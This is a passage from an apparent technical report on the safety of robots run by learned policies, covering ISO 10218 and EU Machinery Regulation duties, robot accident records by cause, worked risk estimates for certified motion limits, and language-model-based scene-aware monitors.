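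Digit 5 also gives visual and sound signals when it is about to move, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (2026) describes other ways to announce a movement, including gaze, displays and preparatory whole-body movements. A person walking at 1.6 m/s reaches the robot in 2.5 s after coming into view 4 m away, but in only about 0.6 s after coming around a blind corner 1 m away, which is enough time to be startled but hardly enough to interpret a light. A robot that slowed down or lowered itself before reaching the corner would give people more warning.

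Agility's chief technology officer, Pras Velagapudi, says that Digit 5 reacts differently depending on the kind of human presence it detects, as Tangermann reports. This could mean the robot doesn't have to sit down whenever someone walks past. But it also gives people nearby more responses to learn, which makes it harder to provide the simple, recognisable fallback that Pagliarani and colleagues recommend.

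Claims Journal describes legged humanoids as less predictable, and a bigger safety risk near people, than similar wheeled machines. Agility's robots have logged more than 65,000 hours, but earlier models had to work behind barriers, so those hours are little evidence of how people react at close range. A better test would be to film workers as they see Digit 5 kneel for the first time and count how many flinch, step back or drop what they are carrying.

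## How standards assign the hazards that motion limits leave

Robot safety standards treat certified limits as one protective measure among many. They also require someone to assess the complete installation before people work near it, including what the robot carries and how it handles the load. This works well when the robot has a fixed job, but if it accepts spoken requests, the assessor lacks much of the information the assessment needs.

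### From robot system to robot application

The 2011 edition of ISO 10218-2 dealt with robot systems, meaning the robot, its end-effector, and the sensors and equipment that support the end-effector. The 2025 edition shifts the emphasis to the robot application, which also includes the workpieces, the task program and any supporting machinery. Nelson Shea (2025), who chaired the ISO working group on industrial robot safety, explains in *Warning! Explicit Content* that the older edition covered parts and intended use only by implication.

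Suppose two factory cells have the same arm, gripper and speed limit, but one handles the hot metal bolts from ISO's example and the other handles the boxes of paper tissues. The same robot system is then used in two robot applications with different risks. Someone who compared the cells by the motion monitor's payload setting could even wrongly conclude that the tissues are more dangerous, because a box of tissues can weigh more than a bolt.

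ISO also avoids the term "collaborative robot" in the new edition because only an application can be collaborative. A force-limited arm may be suitable for handing over sponges next to a worker, but not knives.

### Provisions for payloads, tools and power

Certified limits take up only part of ISO 10218-2:2025. Other clauses deal with subjects that bear on the remaining hazards:

| Subject of the clause | Example of a relevant hazard |
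|---|---|
| Position holding | A stopped arm sags and lowers its load onto a hand |
| Power loss or change | A suction cup loses its vacuum when the pump stops |
| Temperature and fire risks | A hot bolt lands on cardboard |
| Hazardous substances | A container leaks solvent |
| End-effectors | A tool changer releases a tool in mid-air |
| Stopping of associated equipment | The arm stops but a grinder keeps running |
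| Material handling and material flow | Parts pile up at the exit and fall off |
| Status indication and warning devices | A worker takes a paused robot for one that is switched off |

The clause on end-effectors has separate parts on their shape and surfaces, their safety functions and the systems for exchanging them. An annex adds guidance, including measures that prevent grippers from dropping objects.

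Annex A lists significant hazards but cannot cover every application. It is informative, so it sets no requirements. No clause heading concerns a robot that picks the wrong object or performs steps in the wrong order. An integrator has to find such errors through the general risk assessment.

### Maker, integrator and user

The robot's maker follows Part 1, supplies the safety functions and explains how to use them. Nelson Shea notes that the new edition requires more than 20 such functions, up from a few in 2011, and expects the old edition to lapse in spring 2027. A maker who sells the same arm to a bakery and a foundry cannot assess the payload for either.

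The integrator, who follows Part 2 of ISO 10218, must address the hazards that speed and zone limits leave. The integrator assesses the application, chooses the safeguards, checks that they work and writes a handbook that explains the intended use. The user then trains the workers, maintains the cell and keeps to that use.

One firm can hold several of these roles. Nelson Shea points out that many users buy the equipment and assemble it themselves, and that Part 2 then applies to them. The United States has a separate standard on what users of industrial mobile robots have to do, according to Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026).

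A worker who asks a robot aloud to do something new is in effect adding to its task program, which is normally the integrator's work. But the worker makes the request in a few seconds, without a risk assessment and probably without knowing that one is necessary.

### Assessing one pick-and-place job

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), sets out the risk assessment in five steps that closely match those in ISO 12100. Suppose an arm takes forged bolts from a conveyor and drops them into a wheeled bin, one every 10 seconds. Each bolt weighs 0.3 kg and arrives at 150 °C. A worker changes the bin every half hour, which takes one minute.

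1. **Set the limits of the machine.** The integrator records the task, the bolts, the layout and the worker's part in the job. The record also covers foreseeable misuse, such as taking a bolt out of the bin to inspect it.
2. **Identify the hazards.** A bolt can burn the worker or fall on a foot, and the arm can hit someone.
3. **Estimate the risks.** The arm moves 2,880 bolts in an eight-hour shift. If the gripper drops one in 10,000, a bolt falls about every 3.5 shifts. The worker is beside the bin for a thirtieth of the time, so a drop coincides with a bin change about once in 104 shifts. A bolt that falls 1 m lands with 2.9 J, which is more likely to bruise than to break a bone, but the bolt is also hot enough to burn.
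4. **Evaluate the risks.** At 150 °C, the bolts are far above the one-second burn threshold for bare metal, so the integrator has to reduce the risk.
5. **Reduce the risks.** The integrator follows the usual order of measures, starting with the design.

The best measure here is to cool the bolts before the robot picks them up. If a fan halves the difference between the bolts' temperature and the 20 °C room every four minutes, the bolts reach 50 °C in about 8.5 minutes. To allow that much cooling time, the conveyor has to hold about 50 bolts. A worker can touch a 50 °C bolt for almost a minute without a burn.

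A tray under the arm's path can catch dropped bolts, and separation monitoring can stop the arm during bin changes. The integrator then repeats the assessment with these measures. If the fan could fail, for example, a temperature sensor should stop the conveyor before hot bolts reach the robot. The integrator considers the certified limits only at the last step, and they mainly address the risk of the arm hitting someone.

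### The same job with spoken requests

If a learned policy replaces the fixed program, the worker can ask the robot to clear the bench or pass a tool, as well as move the bolts.

| Step | Input from the fixed program | With open spoken requests |
|---|---|---|
| Set the limits: tasks | One known sequence | **Lost:** no complete list of tasks |
| Set the limits: misuse | A few predictable departures from the job | **Lost:** no clear line between use and misuse |
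| Identify the hazards | One type of bolt | **Lost:** no complete list of workpieces |
| Estimate the risks | A drop rate measured with that bolt | No measured rate for unfamiliar objects |
| Evaluate the risks | An estimate for each hazard | No estimate for hazards nobody has identified |
| Reduce the risks | Cooling and a tray suited to the bolt | Measures that may not suit the next object |

Even in a small workshop with 30 objects and 15 places to put them, the robot can carry out 450 simple transfers and 202,500 sequences of two. Most are harmless, but the order can matter, as it did with the plant and the live power strip.

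The workpieces are just as hard to list. A bench may hold a knife, a can of solvent and someone's coffee. The gripper's size and strength rule out large and heavy objects, but not sharp or hot ones.

Foreseeable misuse covers more when a robot understands speech. The regulation limits it to what may result from "readily predictable human behaviour". A worker can't get a robot running a fixed bolt-moving program to fetch coffee, but someone will probably ask a robot that understands speech to do it. The handbook could restrict requests to moving bolts, but the manufacturer would still have to assess what happens when a worker ignores that restriction.

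Testing cannot easily replace the missing lists. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the gripper drops fewer than one object in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 picks in a row without a drop. At 10 seconds per pick, the test takes 83 hours for one kind of bolt. Repeating it for 200 kinds of object would take almost two years on one robot, and the tester might have to repeat the whole series after the policy is retrained.

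Some of the original assessment remains valid. The arm still has the same reach and maximum speed, and the separation distance still holds if the integrator based it on the worst-case stop. Most of the lost inputs concern hazards that certified limits do not address.

### People and loads outside ISO 10218

ISO 10218 covers workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and it assumes that the people near the robot are working adults. It excludes consumer products, service robots that the public can approach, healthcare uses, and robots that lift or transport people. A factory arm moved into a family kitchen is therefore outside the standard, even if its certified limits still work.

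Part 2 also excludes the hazards of some loads, including molten metals, acids and bases, though a hot solid bolt is within its scope. It excludes hygiene and food processing too, so it does not cover contamination from a gripper that has touched raw chicken.

Work that a standard excludes can still be dangerous, and the employer is still responsible for it. The integrator has to find other standards and assess the hazard separately. If the robot runs a fixed program, the integrator does this once, at the start. But a robot that takes spoken requests could pick up a bottle of drain cleaner, which is often a strong base, in the middle of an ordinary shift.

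### Standards for homes and humanoids

ISO 13482 is the main safety standard for robots in homes, and its 2014 edition covers personal care robots. The standard that will replace it, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was a final draft awaiting formal approval in June 2026. The draft covers commercial as well as personal uses but excludes industrial and medical robots. It sets requirements for physical contact between people and robots and adds information on functional safety.

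Neither ISO 10218 nor ISO 13482 fully covers humanoids at work. According to ISO's proposal for a new standard, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of moving around, while ISO 13482 does not address industrial settings. The most obvious risk of moving around is a fall after a loss of power, which AgriTechTomorrow's *International robotic safety conference 2025* (2026) lists as a residual risk of humanoids.

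ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* (ISO 25785-1) is meant to fill the gap. It covers legged and other self-balancing robots in workplaces without public access. In June 2026 it was a committee draft, an earlier stage than the ISO 13482 revision. It excludes homes and the same dangerous loads as ISO 10218-2. ISO plans to develop a second part, on integration, separately. Until that part is published, humanoids lack their own counterpart to ISO 10218-2, which covers workpieces and task programs.

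None of five planned ISO texts on humanoid and legged robots had been published, according to a guide that Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) summarised in September 2026. Even so, about 7,000 full-size humanoids were sold in 2025, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), which reproduces an industry federation's press release. The federation names safety standards among the obstacles to wider use.

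Several bodies are writing rules at once. The engineering association IEEE (2025) warns that they could produce conflicting requirements unless they agree on how to classify humanoids and assess their risks. ISO has a working draft of requirements common to industrial and service robots, which could help prevent such conflicts.

China has proposed writing 100 or more major humanoid standards by 2028, as reported in Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). On 2 December 2026, its industry ministry announced a consultation on plans for nine mandatory standards, including ones on mechanical safety, electrical safety and ethical design (周 and 张, *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, 2026). Manufacturers cannot yet build to these standards, which are still only planned.

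### The EU Machinery Regulation

ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. The EU Machinery Regulation is law and applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive. Some guides give 14 January because the EU corrected the dates after publication, according to IBF Solutions. The regulation covers consumers as well as workers, but it excludes household appliances that fall under EU rules for low-voltage or radio equipment. Its definitions leave unclear whether a humanoid that does housework counts as such an appliance.

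The manufacturer of a machine with "self-evolving behaviour" must assess hazards that may arise later from the intended evolution of that behaviour, if they are foreseeable when the machine goes on sale. It must always be possible to correct the machine. Neither the machine nor its operators may change safety settings in a way that creates a hazard, even while the machine is learning.

A policy that keeps learning after release clearly belongs here, but one whose network is fixed at release is harder to classify, because it may act differently in a new scene without having changed. The regulation does not define the term. INRS, the French institute for occupational safety, reports that the European Commission plans to publish a guide to the regulation's terms and duties by January 2027.

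The control system of a self-evolving machine must also keep it within its "defined task and movement space". Motion monitoring can enforce the movement space through a zone limit, but it cannot enforce the task. How much the rule restricts the machine also depends on how narrowly the manufacturer defines the task, since a definition such as "whatever the user asks for" would exclude no request.

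The regulation prohibits a machine from dropping or ejecting any piece it holds, even when the power fails. An emergency stop must act as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks". An arm that throws its payload when someone presses the emergency stop would therefore be hard to defend, however short its stopping distance.

The manufacturer also has to minimise the psychological stress that operators face. Where relevant, a self-evolving machine has to respond to people appropriately and communicate what it will do and why. "Operator" includes people who install, clean or repair the machine, but not a passing visitor. A separate requirement on moving parts covers stress from interacting with the machine and is not limited to operators. Neither requirement sets a measurable threshold, so a manufacturer would have to choose one, such as the 15 per cent reaction rate that Kirschner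 and colleagues used.

In July 2026, the European Union moved most of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI in machinery into the Machinery Regulation. The Commission has to add them to the regulation in time for them to apply by 2 August 2028. They will cover AI used as a safety component, including AI whose failure endangers people, if the machine belongs to a category subject to third-party assessment.

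A learned policy that only moves the arm might not be subject to these requirements. In a memorandum in the Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026), the UK government interprets the rules as excluding AI used solely for automation or convenience, and expects few machines to fall under them at present. If a robot can scald someone through permitted motion, however, its manufacturer would have a weak argument that the motion monitor provides the safety and the policy only performs the task.

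### Whether the existing duty is enough

On one reading, the law already covers learned policies, because the duty to assess a machine's hazards applies whatever software controls it. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes that the essential safety requirements apply in full even though harmonised standards for AI in machinery do not yet exist. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to assess risks now, using current technical standards and taking account of the state of science. On this reading, a manufacturer who cannot assess what the robot would do with a knife must prevent it from handling knives.

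The opposing reading is that nobody can complete the assessment for open-ended tasks. The regulation defines machinery largely as parts joined "for a specific application", and the assessment begins by setting the machine's limits. A general household robot has no specific application in the usual sense. Sinha and colleagues' view that nobody can list every constraint on such a robot supports this reading. *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* criticizes the regulation more broadly as a limited and conservative response to the European Parliament's 2017 call for a law on smart robots.

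A manufacturer could assess classes of object instead of listing every object individually. For example, the robot might be allowed to carry anything under 2 kg and below 50 °C that has no blade and contains no liquid. This makes the assessment manageable, but the robot then has to put each object in the right class. It can get this wrong, as did the model that mistook a doll for a bag, so the manufacturer would need evidence that the robot classifies objects reliably enough to protect people.

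Under the regulation, if the state of the art does not allow a manufacturer to meet every objective, the design must come as close as possible to meeting them. This could excuse a small residual risk after a thorough assessment, but it hardly justifies selling a robot for tasks that nobody has assessed when the manufacturer could restrict it to fewer tasks.

The duty therefore seems to apply to learned policies already, and a manufacturer can fulfil it when something other than the policy restricts the robot's tasks and objects, as with the robot that sorts empty plastic bottles behind a locked door. For a robot that attempts whatever anyone asks, the manufacturer has no complete list of tasks and objects to assess, and a handbook that tells people to ask only for safe things does not provide one. The regulation allows such warnings only for the risks that remain after design and protective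 measures.

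## How much risk the limits remove from a learned policy

Certified limits remove much of the risk of impact and crushing, but only a little of the risk from dropped loads, harmful tools, task-level errors and startled people. How much safer they make a robot therefore depends largely on how much of its risk comes from impact and crushing. Accident records give some evidence of this, but most of them involve robots that run fixed programs in factories.

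### A weighted sum

Let $w_i$ be the share of a robot's total risk that comes through route $i$ when the robot has no certified limits, and let $e_i$ be the fraction of that route's risk that the limits remove. The shares add up to 1, and the limits remove a total of

$$R = \sum_i w_i e_i$$

Risk here is the frequency of each kind of injury multiplied by its severity.

The two cases below are illustrative. Both assume that the limits remove 90 per cent of the risk of impact and crushing, and 10 per cent of all other risk.

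| | Factory cell | Shared kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Share of risk from impact and crushing | 85% | 30% |
| Removed through impact and crushing | 76.5% | 27% |
| Removed through all other routes | 1.5% | 7% |
| **Total removed** | **78%** | **34%** |

More reliable limits would hardly help in the kitchen. Even if they removed all the risk of impact and crushing, the total reduction in risk would rise only from 34 to 37 per cent.

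The percentages do not show which robot is safer. A light kitchen robot might start with a tenth of the risk of a heavy factory arm. The 66 per cent of its risk that remains under the limits would then equal 6.6 per cent of the arm's original risk, compared with the 22 per cent that remains for the arm.

### Accident records by cause

Korean records come closest to the factory case. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) classified 369 accidents from 2009 to 2019. The robot trapped or crushed someone in 191 of them, and another 134 were collisions. Parts or tools flying off the robot hit only 12 people.

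Deaths in the United States show a similar pattern. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) found 41 deaths. In 25 of them, people were caught in running machinery, and in 5 they were struck by an object or equipment. The total depends on what counts as a robot. The same institute, NIOSH, had earlier counted 61 deaths for the shorter period from 1992 to 2015, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *NIOSH Creates Robotics Research Center* (2017).

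Less serious injuries are more varied. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,076 claims, 85 per cent of which involved no more than a week off work. Contact with objects and equipment caused 58 per cent of the injuries. Most of the others came from overexertion, falls and exposure to harmful substances or environments.

A Finnish study differs most from the rest. Sghaier and Charpentier (2012), in *La problématique de l'utilisation des robots industriels en matière de sécurité*, report that robot movements caused 21 per cent of its 67 accidents, while the handling of loads or tools caused 39 per cent. The 39 per cent may include accidents with loads that workers were carrying themselves. But Malm, Viitaniemi and colleagues point out in *Safety of interactive robotics* that robots in Finland typically work close to people.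 Finnish accidents may therefore be a better guide to shared spaces than accidents in fenced cells.

The last column below gives the result of the calculation for each record, using the same 90 and 10 per cent as before. The calculation assumes that all recorded accidents are equally severe.

| Record | Cases | Impact and crushing | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean accidents, 2009–2019 | 369 | 88% | 80% |
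| US deaths, 1992–2017 | 41 | 73% | 69% |
| Ohio claims, 2001–2020 | 1,076 | 58% | 56% |
| Finnish accidents | 67 | 21% | 27% |

The share of risk the limits remove therefore ranges from about a quarter to four fifths, depending on the record used. Some of this spread comes from differences in classification. The Ohio figures include 222 overexertion claims, many from lifting robot parts or loading workpieces. Without these claims, contact accounts for 73 per cent of the injuries and the limits would remove 68 per cent of the risk. But 165 of the contact claims involved workers who struck themselves against something, and limits on a robot's motion can't stop a worker from walking into a parked arm.

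How a database selects its cases also affects its figures. Eurogip's *Prévention dans le domaine de la robotique collaborative à l'international* reports that 26 per cent of 31 French accidents from 1997 to 2010 were fatal, compared with two deaths in 449 German accidents from 2011 to 2014. The French rate is about 60 times the German one, probably in part because the French database draws on accident investigations, which tend to follow serious injuries. The German figures are not divided by cause, so they cannot be used to calculate the share of accidents due to each cause.

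### Two deaths

In 1984, a US worker entered the range of a die-casting robot without shutting off its power. The robot pinned the worker against a steel safety pole, according to OSHA's *Robotics*. *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* (Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin, 1986) describes the case as the first publicly documented death of its kind in the country. A speed limit alone might not have saved the worker, because an arm can crush someone slowly. Separation monitoring or a force limit could have stopped the arm in time.

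In November 2023, a robot at a South Korean vegetable packing plant seized a robot installation company's employee who had come to check it, and crushed him to death against a conveyor belt. The Asia Business Daily's headline, *Robot Mistakes Person for Box... 40s Worker Dies in Crushing Accident*, attributes the death to a recognition error. But according to Quartz's *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death*, police said early evidence pointed more to human error than to a fault in the machine.

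If the robot did mistake the man for a box, a task-level error killed him by crushing. Accident statistics would count the death as crushing, which is right for the weighted sum because a force limit works the same way whatever made the arm grab someone. A force limit would not help if a robot made the same mistake with a bottle of bleach, because the harm would not come from the robot's force.

### Why factory records transfer poorly

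Most robot accidents happen outside normal operation, as the ILO Encyclopaedia (2011) notes. During production, a fence usually keeps people away from the arm, but they get close to set it up, clear a jam or repair it. At least 24 of the 41 US deaths involved maintenance, as did 43 per cent of the Korean accidents.

A kitchen robot running a learned policy works near people during normal operation. The worker in the earlier bolt-moving example stood beside the bin for a thirtieth of the shift. A kitchen robot that has someone beside it half the time exposes people 15 times as much to whatever it drops, spills or holds out. The people near it also differ from those in factory records, which include no toddlers and few visitors.

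A robot running a learned policy also handles different objects. An arm that has moved only the same plastic part for ten years has had no chance to scald anyone with hot liquid. Burns make up a low share of the injuries in factory records, 2.4 per cent of the diagnoses in Ohio, partly because of what those robots were given to carry.

Injury records can miss delayed injuries entirely, such as food poisoning from a contaminated salad. Compensation claims also leave out family members and passers-by, because they cover only workers. Even direct injuries are hard to find. Layne had to search accident descriptions for words such as "robot" because the official codes had no category for robots. CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* suggests that a standard classification would help.

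One source of bias works in the limits' favour. The shares in the formula describe a robot without limits, but many of the robots in the records already had fences, speed limits or other safeguards. If such measures had already removed 90 per cent of the impact risk and 10 per cent of the rest, the 58 per cent in Ohio would be what remained of a much larger share:

$$w = \frac{0.58/0.1}{0.58/0.1 + 0.42/0.9} \approx 0.93$$

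The limits would then have removed about 84 per cent of the original risk, rather than 56 per cent. This is an upper estimate because it assumes that every robot in the Ohio data had working safeguards. Nearly a third of the claims involved robots that Suresh and colleagues could identify as uncaged.

### The argument that limits are enough

Sghaier and Charpentier conclude from 30 French accidents, ten of them fatal, that collision is the main risk of industrial robots. Malm, of the Finnish research centre VTT, argues in a paper on collaborative robots that slowing the robot, with adequate safety controls, can reduce impact forces to an acceptable level in most applications. Where the risks are severe, the integrator can add separation or a monitored stop. Neither source discusses learned policies, but their reasoning extends easily to them. If most of the severe injuries come from being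 struck or trapped, and the limits prevent those injuries whatever software moves the arm, a learned policy should be about as safe as a fixed program.

There is good evidence for the first premise in factories, including the Korean accidents, the US deaths, and 77 accidents from OSHA's severe injury reports for 2015 to 2022. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) found that stationary robots mainly caused finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso, while mobile robots mainly broke legs and feet.

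There is also evidence that many accidents involved robots without the protection these limits provide. *Errors in Human-Robot Interaction Accidents* (Guo, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) analysed 262 accident reports to find which human mistakes and robot failures occurred together. In the most common combination, a worker entered the cell without locking out the power and the robot could not detect the worker and stop. Separation monitoring addresses this situation by detecting the worker and stopping the robot.

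It is less certain whether limits have reduced injuries in practice. Robot-related claims in Ohio fell by 51 per cent over 20 years, and Suresh and colleagues suggest that new safety standards may have contributed. However, they had no reliable employee counts, so they could not calculate injury rates. Claims could also have fallen because fewer people worked near robots or because large employers began to insure themselves.

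Limits also protect people only while they are active. Eurogip notes that maintenance usually requires a mode in which some safety devices don't work. In the French accidents that Sghaier and Charpentier studied, the most frequent cause was unauthorised access, where the operator got round the guarded entrances or disabled a safety device. Suppose 40 per cent of the impact risk in the factory cell arises while someone has switched off or bypassed the limits. The fraction of impact risk that the limits remove then falls from 0.9 to 0.54, and the share of total risk they remove falls from 78 to 47 per cent.

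A learned policy could reduce risk if it let the robot clear its own jams and recover from similar problems, because people would have fewer reasons to enter the cell. Layne found descriptions of the maintenance work for 17 deaths, 12 of which happened during unjamming, sensor cleaning or troubleshooting.

The best-supported premise is that the limits hold whatever the policy does, provided that the integrator has based them on the worst-case stop. This follows from how a motion monitor works, not from accident statistics. But it guarantees only that the arm stays within the limits, so the robot is safe only if the other ways it can cause harm are minor.

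### The argument that they are not

Researchers working on general-purpose robots, such as Sinha and Tsai and their colleagues, doubt that the limits are enough. Safety bodies also treat some of the remaining hazards separately from collisions. INRS guidance on collaborative robots lists burns separately from impact and crushing. Eurogip mentions tool and workpiece risks, and cites French labour ministry guidance that a dangerous tool needs a guard or equivalent protection before a robot may use it in a collaborative application.

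The argument holds only if people spend more time near the robot, its objects and tasks change, and the limits do little to reduce the resulting hazards. People do spend more time near any robot that helps in a kitchen, though not near one that works alone at night. Owners usually buy a robot with a learned policy because it can handle changing objects and tasks, but an owner who uses it only to fold towels takes on little of the added risk.

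The third is partly wrong, because limits affect the other routes unequally. With a speed limit, the arm throws objects less far and is less likely to lose its grip when it stops. A force limit can keep a stab shallow, but neither limit affects what the robot pours into a cup. The table below divides the kitchen's risk into five routes, again with invented figures.

| Route | Share of risk | Fraction removed | Risk removed |
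|---|---|---|---|
| Impact and crushing | 30% | 0.9 | 27% |
| Dropped and thrown payloads | 15% | 0.3 | 4.5% |
| Sharp, hot or otherwise harmful objects | 20% | 0.3 | 6% |
| Task-level errors | 25% | 0 | 0% |
| Reactions to unexpected motion | 10% | 0.1 | 1% |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **38.5%** |

These more generous values raise the total by less than 5 percentage points. Under strict separation, with the robot stopping whenever anyone came within reach, the limits might remove 70 per cent of the risk from payloads and 90 per cent of the risk from harmful objects, for a total of about 57 per cent. But the robot could then no longer hand anyone a cup, and it would stand still for much of the time that people were cooking. The 21 industrial robot users that INRS surveyed in 2015 had similar reservations about collaborative robots, citing low speeds, long safety distances and lost productivity,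 but they were also concerned about collisions and thrown parts.

Factory records are some evidence that the other routes matter. Guo and colleagues' list of robot failures includes grippers that lost their hold and end-effectors with overheated surfaces. But the records do not show that these routes will dominate in homes. Benchmarks don't show it either, because they measure how often a robot completes a task unsafely, not how often it injures someone. The kitchen's 30 per cent could be 50, and the limits would then remove half the risk under the original assumptions.

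On this evidence, certified limits probably remove most of the risk when a learned policy handles a few harmless objects in a cell that people seldom enter. The same conclusion is hard to defend for a robot that works among people and handles whatever it finds. For that robot, the limits would also have to remove most of the risk from the other ways it can cause harm, or those would have to be rare, and nobody has shown either.

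### Risk that the limits create or move

A protective stop can shake a payload loose, so the fraction of risk removed for dropped and thrown payloads can be negative. The calculation so far has excluded this possibility. If stops raised the kitchen's risk from this route by 20 per cent instead of lowering it by 30, the total share of risk removed in the five-route table would fall from 38.5 to 31 per cent.

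Changes in where people stand can matter more. Malm (2022), in *Safety design process for collaborative robots*, observes that people assume collaborative robots are safer than other industrial robots, but that working close to them can create new risks. A company may install force limits precisely so that it can take down a fence. If people then spend $k$ times as long near the robot, and risk rises in proportion to that time, the risk after installing the limits is

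$$k\,(1 - R)$$

times what it was before. In the factory cell, where $R$ is 0.78, the limits stop paying off once people spend about 4.5 times as long near the robot. A worker who used to be there for 20 minutes a day and now stays for two hours faces 32 per cent more risk than before. In the kitchen, where $R$ is 0.34, an increase of about half is enough to cancel the benefit.

The proportion is only a rough guide. Someone who works beside a robot every day may learn to keep clear of it, and impacts from a force-limited arm may cause mostly bruises. Familiarity can also make people careless, and Quartz reports that the Korean death raised public concern about the false sense of security such machines may give. According to Eurogip, fear of contact can instead make workers watch the robot constantly, which takes extra concentration and can cause psychological strain over time.

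An integrator can avoid much of this change by keeping people as far from the robot as before, even after the limits allow them closer. If someone only has to refill a tray twice an hour, there is little benefit in having them sit next to the robot for the rest of the shift.

### Severity

Each cause's share of injuries can vary greatly depending on whether injuries are counted or weighted by cost. In Ohio, contact accounted for 58 per cent of claims but 41 per cent of costs, while falls accounted for 11 per cent of claims and 30 per cent of costs.

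| Cause of the claim | Average cost | Median cost |
|---|---|---|
| Falls, slips and trips | $21,498 | $767 |
| Overexertion | $10,121 | $885 |
| Contact with objects and equipment | $5,503 | $508 |
| Harmful exposure | $782 | $279 |

The medians are much closer together than the averages, so a few severe injuries account for most of the difference. Five falls in the construction sector cost about $1.27 million. Without them, falls would make up 17 per cent of the total cost instead of 30.

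Using contact's share of claim costs instead of its share of claim numbers in the original calculation lowers the estimated risk removed from 56 to 43 per cent. Cost is an imperfect measure of severity. The single death in the Ohio data cost about $155,000, while the six permanent total disabilities averaged about $678,000 each. A measure that ranked death above disability would produce different shares.

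The low cost of harmful exposures favours the limits, since it suggests that burns and similar injuries around factory robots are usually minor. Such injuries may be more serious around a robot that carries boiling oil past people who aren't wearing gloves or goggles.

Rare disasters are the hardest to weigh. Suppose a kitchen robot without limits bruises someone ten times a year and causes a serious house fire once in 200 years. If a bruise counts as one unit of harm and a fire as 5,000, the bruises add up to 10 units a year and the fire averages 25. Bruises make up more than 99.9 per cent of the incidents but only 29 per cent of the harm. Limits that prevent nine bruises out of ten and one fire out of ten would cut the household's injuries by 90 per cent but its risk by only a third. The household probably couldn't detect the difference from its own accident log for decades.

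## Monitors that take account of objects and tasks

To reduce the risks that remain under certified limits, researchers are developing scene-aware monitors, which restrict a robot's motion based on which objects are present and how they could damage each other or hurt people. These monitors cover more hazards, but they rely on cameras and AI models that make mistakes far more often than a safety-rated function is allowed to.

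### From a camera image to a changed path

Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup of water to a spot beside a laptop, and the shortest path crosses the keyboard. A typical scene-aware monitor works in four steps.

1. **Recognise the objects.** A depth camera records the colour and distance of each point in view. One neural network outlines the objects and another labels them, which gives the laptop a name, a position and a shape.
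2. **Infer the dangerous relations.** A language model, given the objects and what the arm is holding, judges that the cup should not pass above the laptop.
3. **Turn the relation into a region.** The software extends the laptop's shape upwards into a column that the cup must stay out of.
4. **Alter the motion.** A filter changes each velocity command as little as it can while keeping the cup outside the column.

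The filter in the last step often uses a control barrier function, a quantity $h$ that is positive in safe positions and zero at the boundary. In a simple version, $h$ is the distance from the cup to the column, and the filter allows only motion that satisfies

$$\dot{h} \geq -\alpha h$$

where $\dot{h}$ is the rate at which the distance changes. If $\alpha$ is 2 per second, the cup may approach at up to 0.2 m/s from 10 cm away and 0.1 m/s from 5 cm, but may not cross the boundary. Motion along the boundary leaves $h$ unchanged, so the cup can go round the laptop.

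The column has to be wider than the laptop because water spilled from a cup moving at 0.25 m/s travels about 6 cm horizontally as it falls 30 cm. Even with a wide column, water can still land on the table and run under the laptop.

If the arm carries a dry sponge instead, the language model should identify no danger, and the arm can take the straight path. But if the labelling network labels the laptop as a tray, the column never appears and the filter lets the cup through.

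### Keep-out regions from a language model

Brunke, Zhang and colleagues built an early monitor of this kind for a Franka arm, described in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (2024). For each object in the scene, they asked GPT-4o whether any of 12 spatial relations to the held object, such as "above" or "around", was unsafe. They repeated each question and took the majority answer. They also asked whether the arm should be cautious near the object and whether it could freely rotate what it was holding. For the cup and the laptop, the answers were that the arm should avoid the space above the laptop, approach it slowly and keep the cup upright.

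On a test set of more than 50 constraints, this method found 99 per cent of the correct ones, but only 60 per cent of the constraints it produced were correct. At those rates, a scene with 100 hazards would get 99 useful restrictions and 66 unnecessary ones. Brunke and colleagues adjusted the prompt until it was accurate enough on their validation data, so the results could be worse with new objects.

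They then steered the real arm by hand through 40 runs, using a cup of water, a lit candle, a knife and a sponge. When the arm carried water near a laptop and books, it violated a constraint 42 per cent of the time with an ordinary collision filter and never with the scene-aware one. In a kitchen, the scene-aware filter also stopped learned policies from putting a metal cup in a microwave or a pressurised spray can on a stove.

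The absence of violations shows that the filter reliably enforced the constraints it was given. But the test counted only violations of constraints that the language model had produced, so it could not show whether those constraints were complete. The tilt limit was weaker than the keep-out regions because the filter penalised rotation without forbidding it. Nothing in the scenes moved except the arm and what it held, and Brunke and colleagues report no trials with people nearby.

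### Risk fields

A keep-out region treats every point as either allowed or forbidden. A risk field instead gives each point in the workspace a number, which can take account of distance, direction and obstacles. In *Foundation-Model-Guided Topology-Aware Semantic Risk Fields for Manipulation*, a language model rates how dangerous the held object is on each of six sides of another object. The software then reduces the risk where something stands between them, using the ratio

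$$A = \frac{d_{direct}}{d_{path}}$$

of the straight-line distance to the shortest path through free space. For a cup held above a table with a laptop underneath, the direct distance was 23 cm and the path round the table was 39.5 cm, so $A$ was 0.58. Together with the field's other terms, this cut the calculated risk to about three millionths of its unshielded value. The size of the cut comes from the chosen formula, not from measured spills, and water could still run off the edge of the table.

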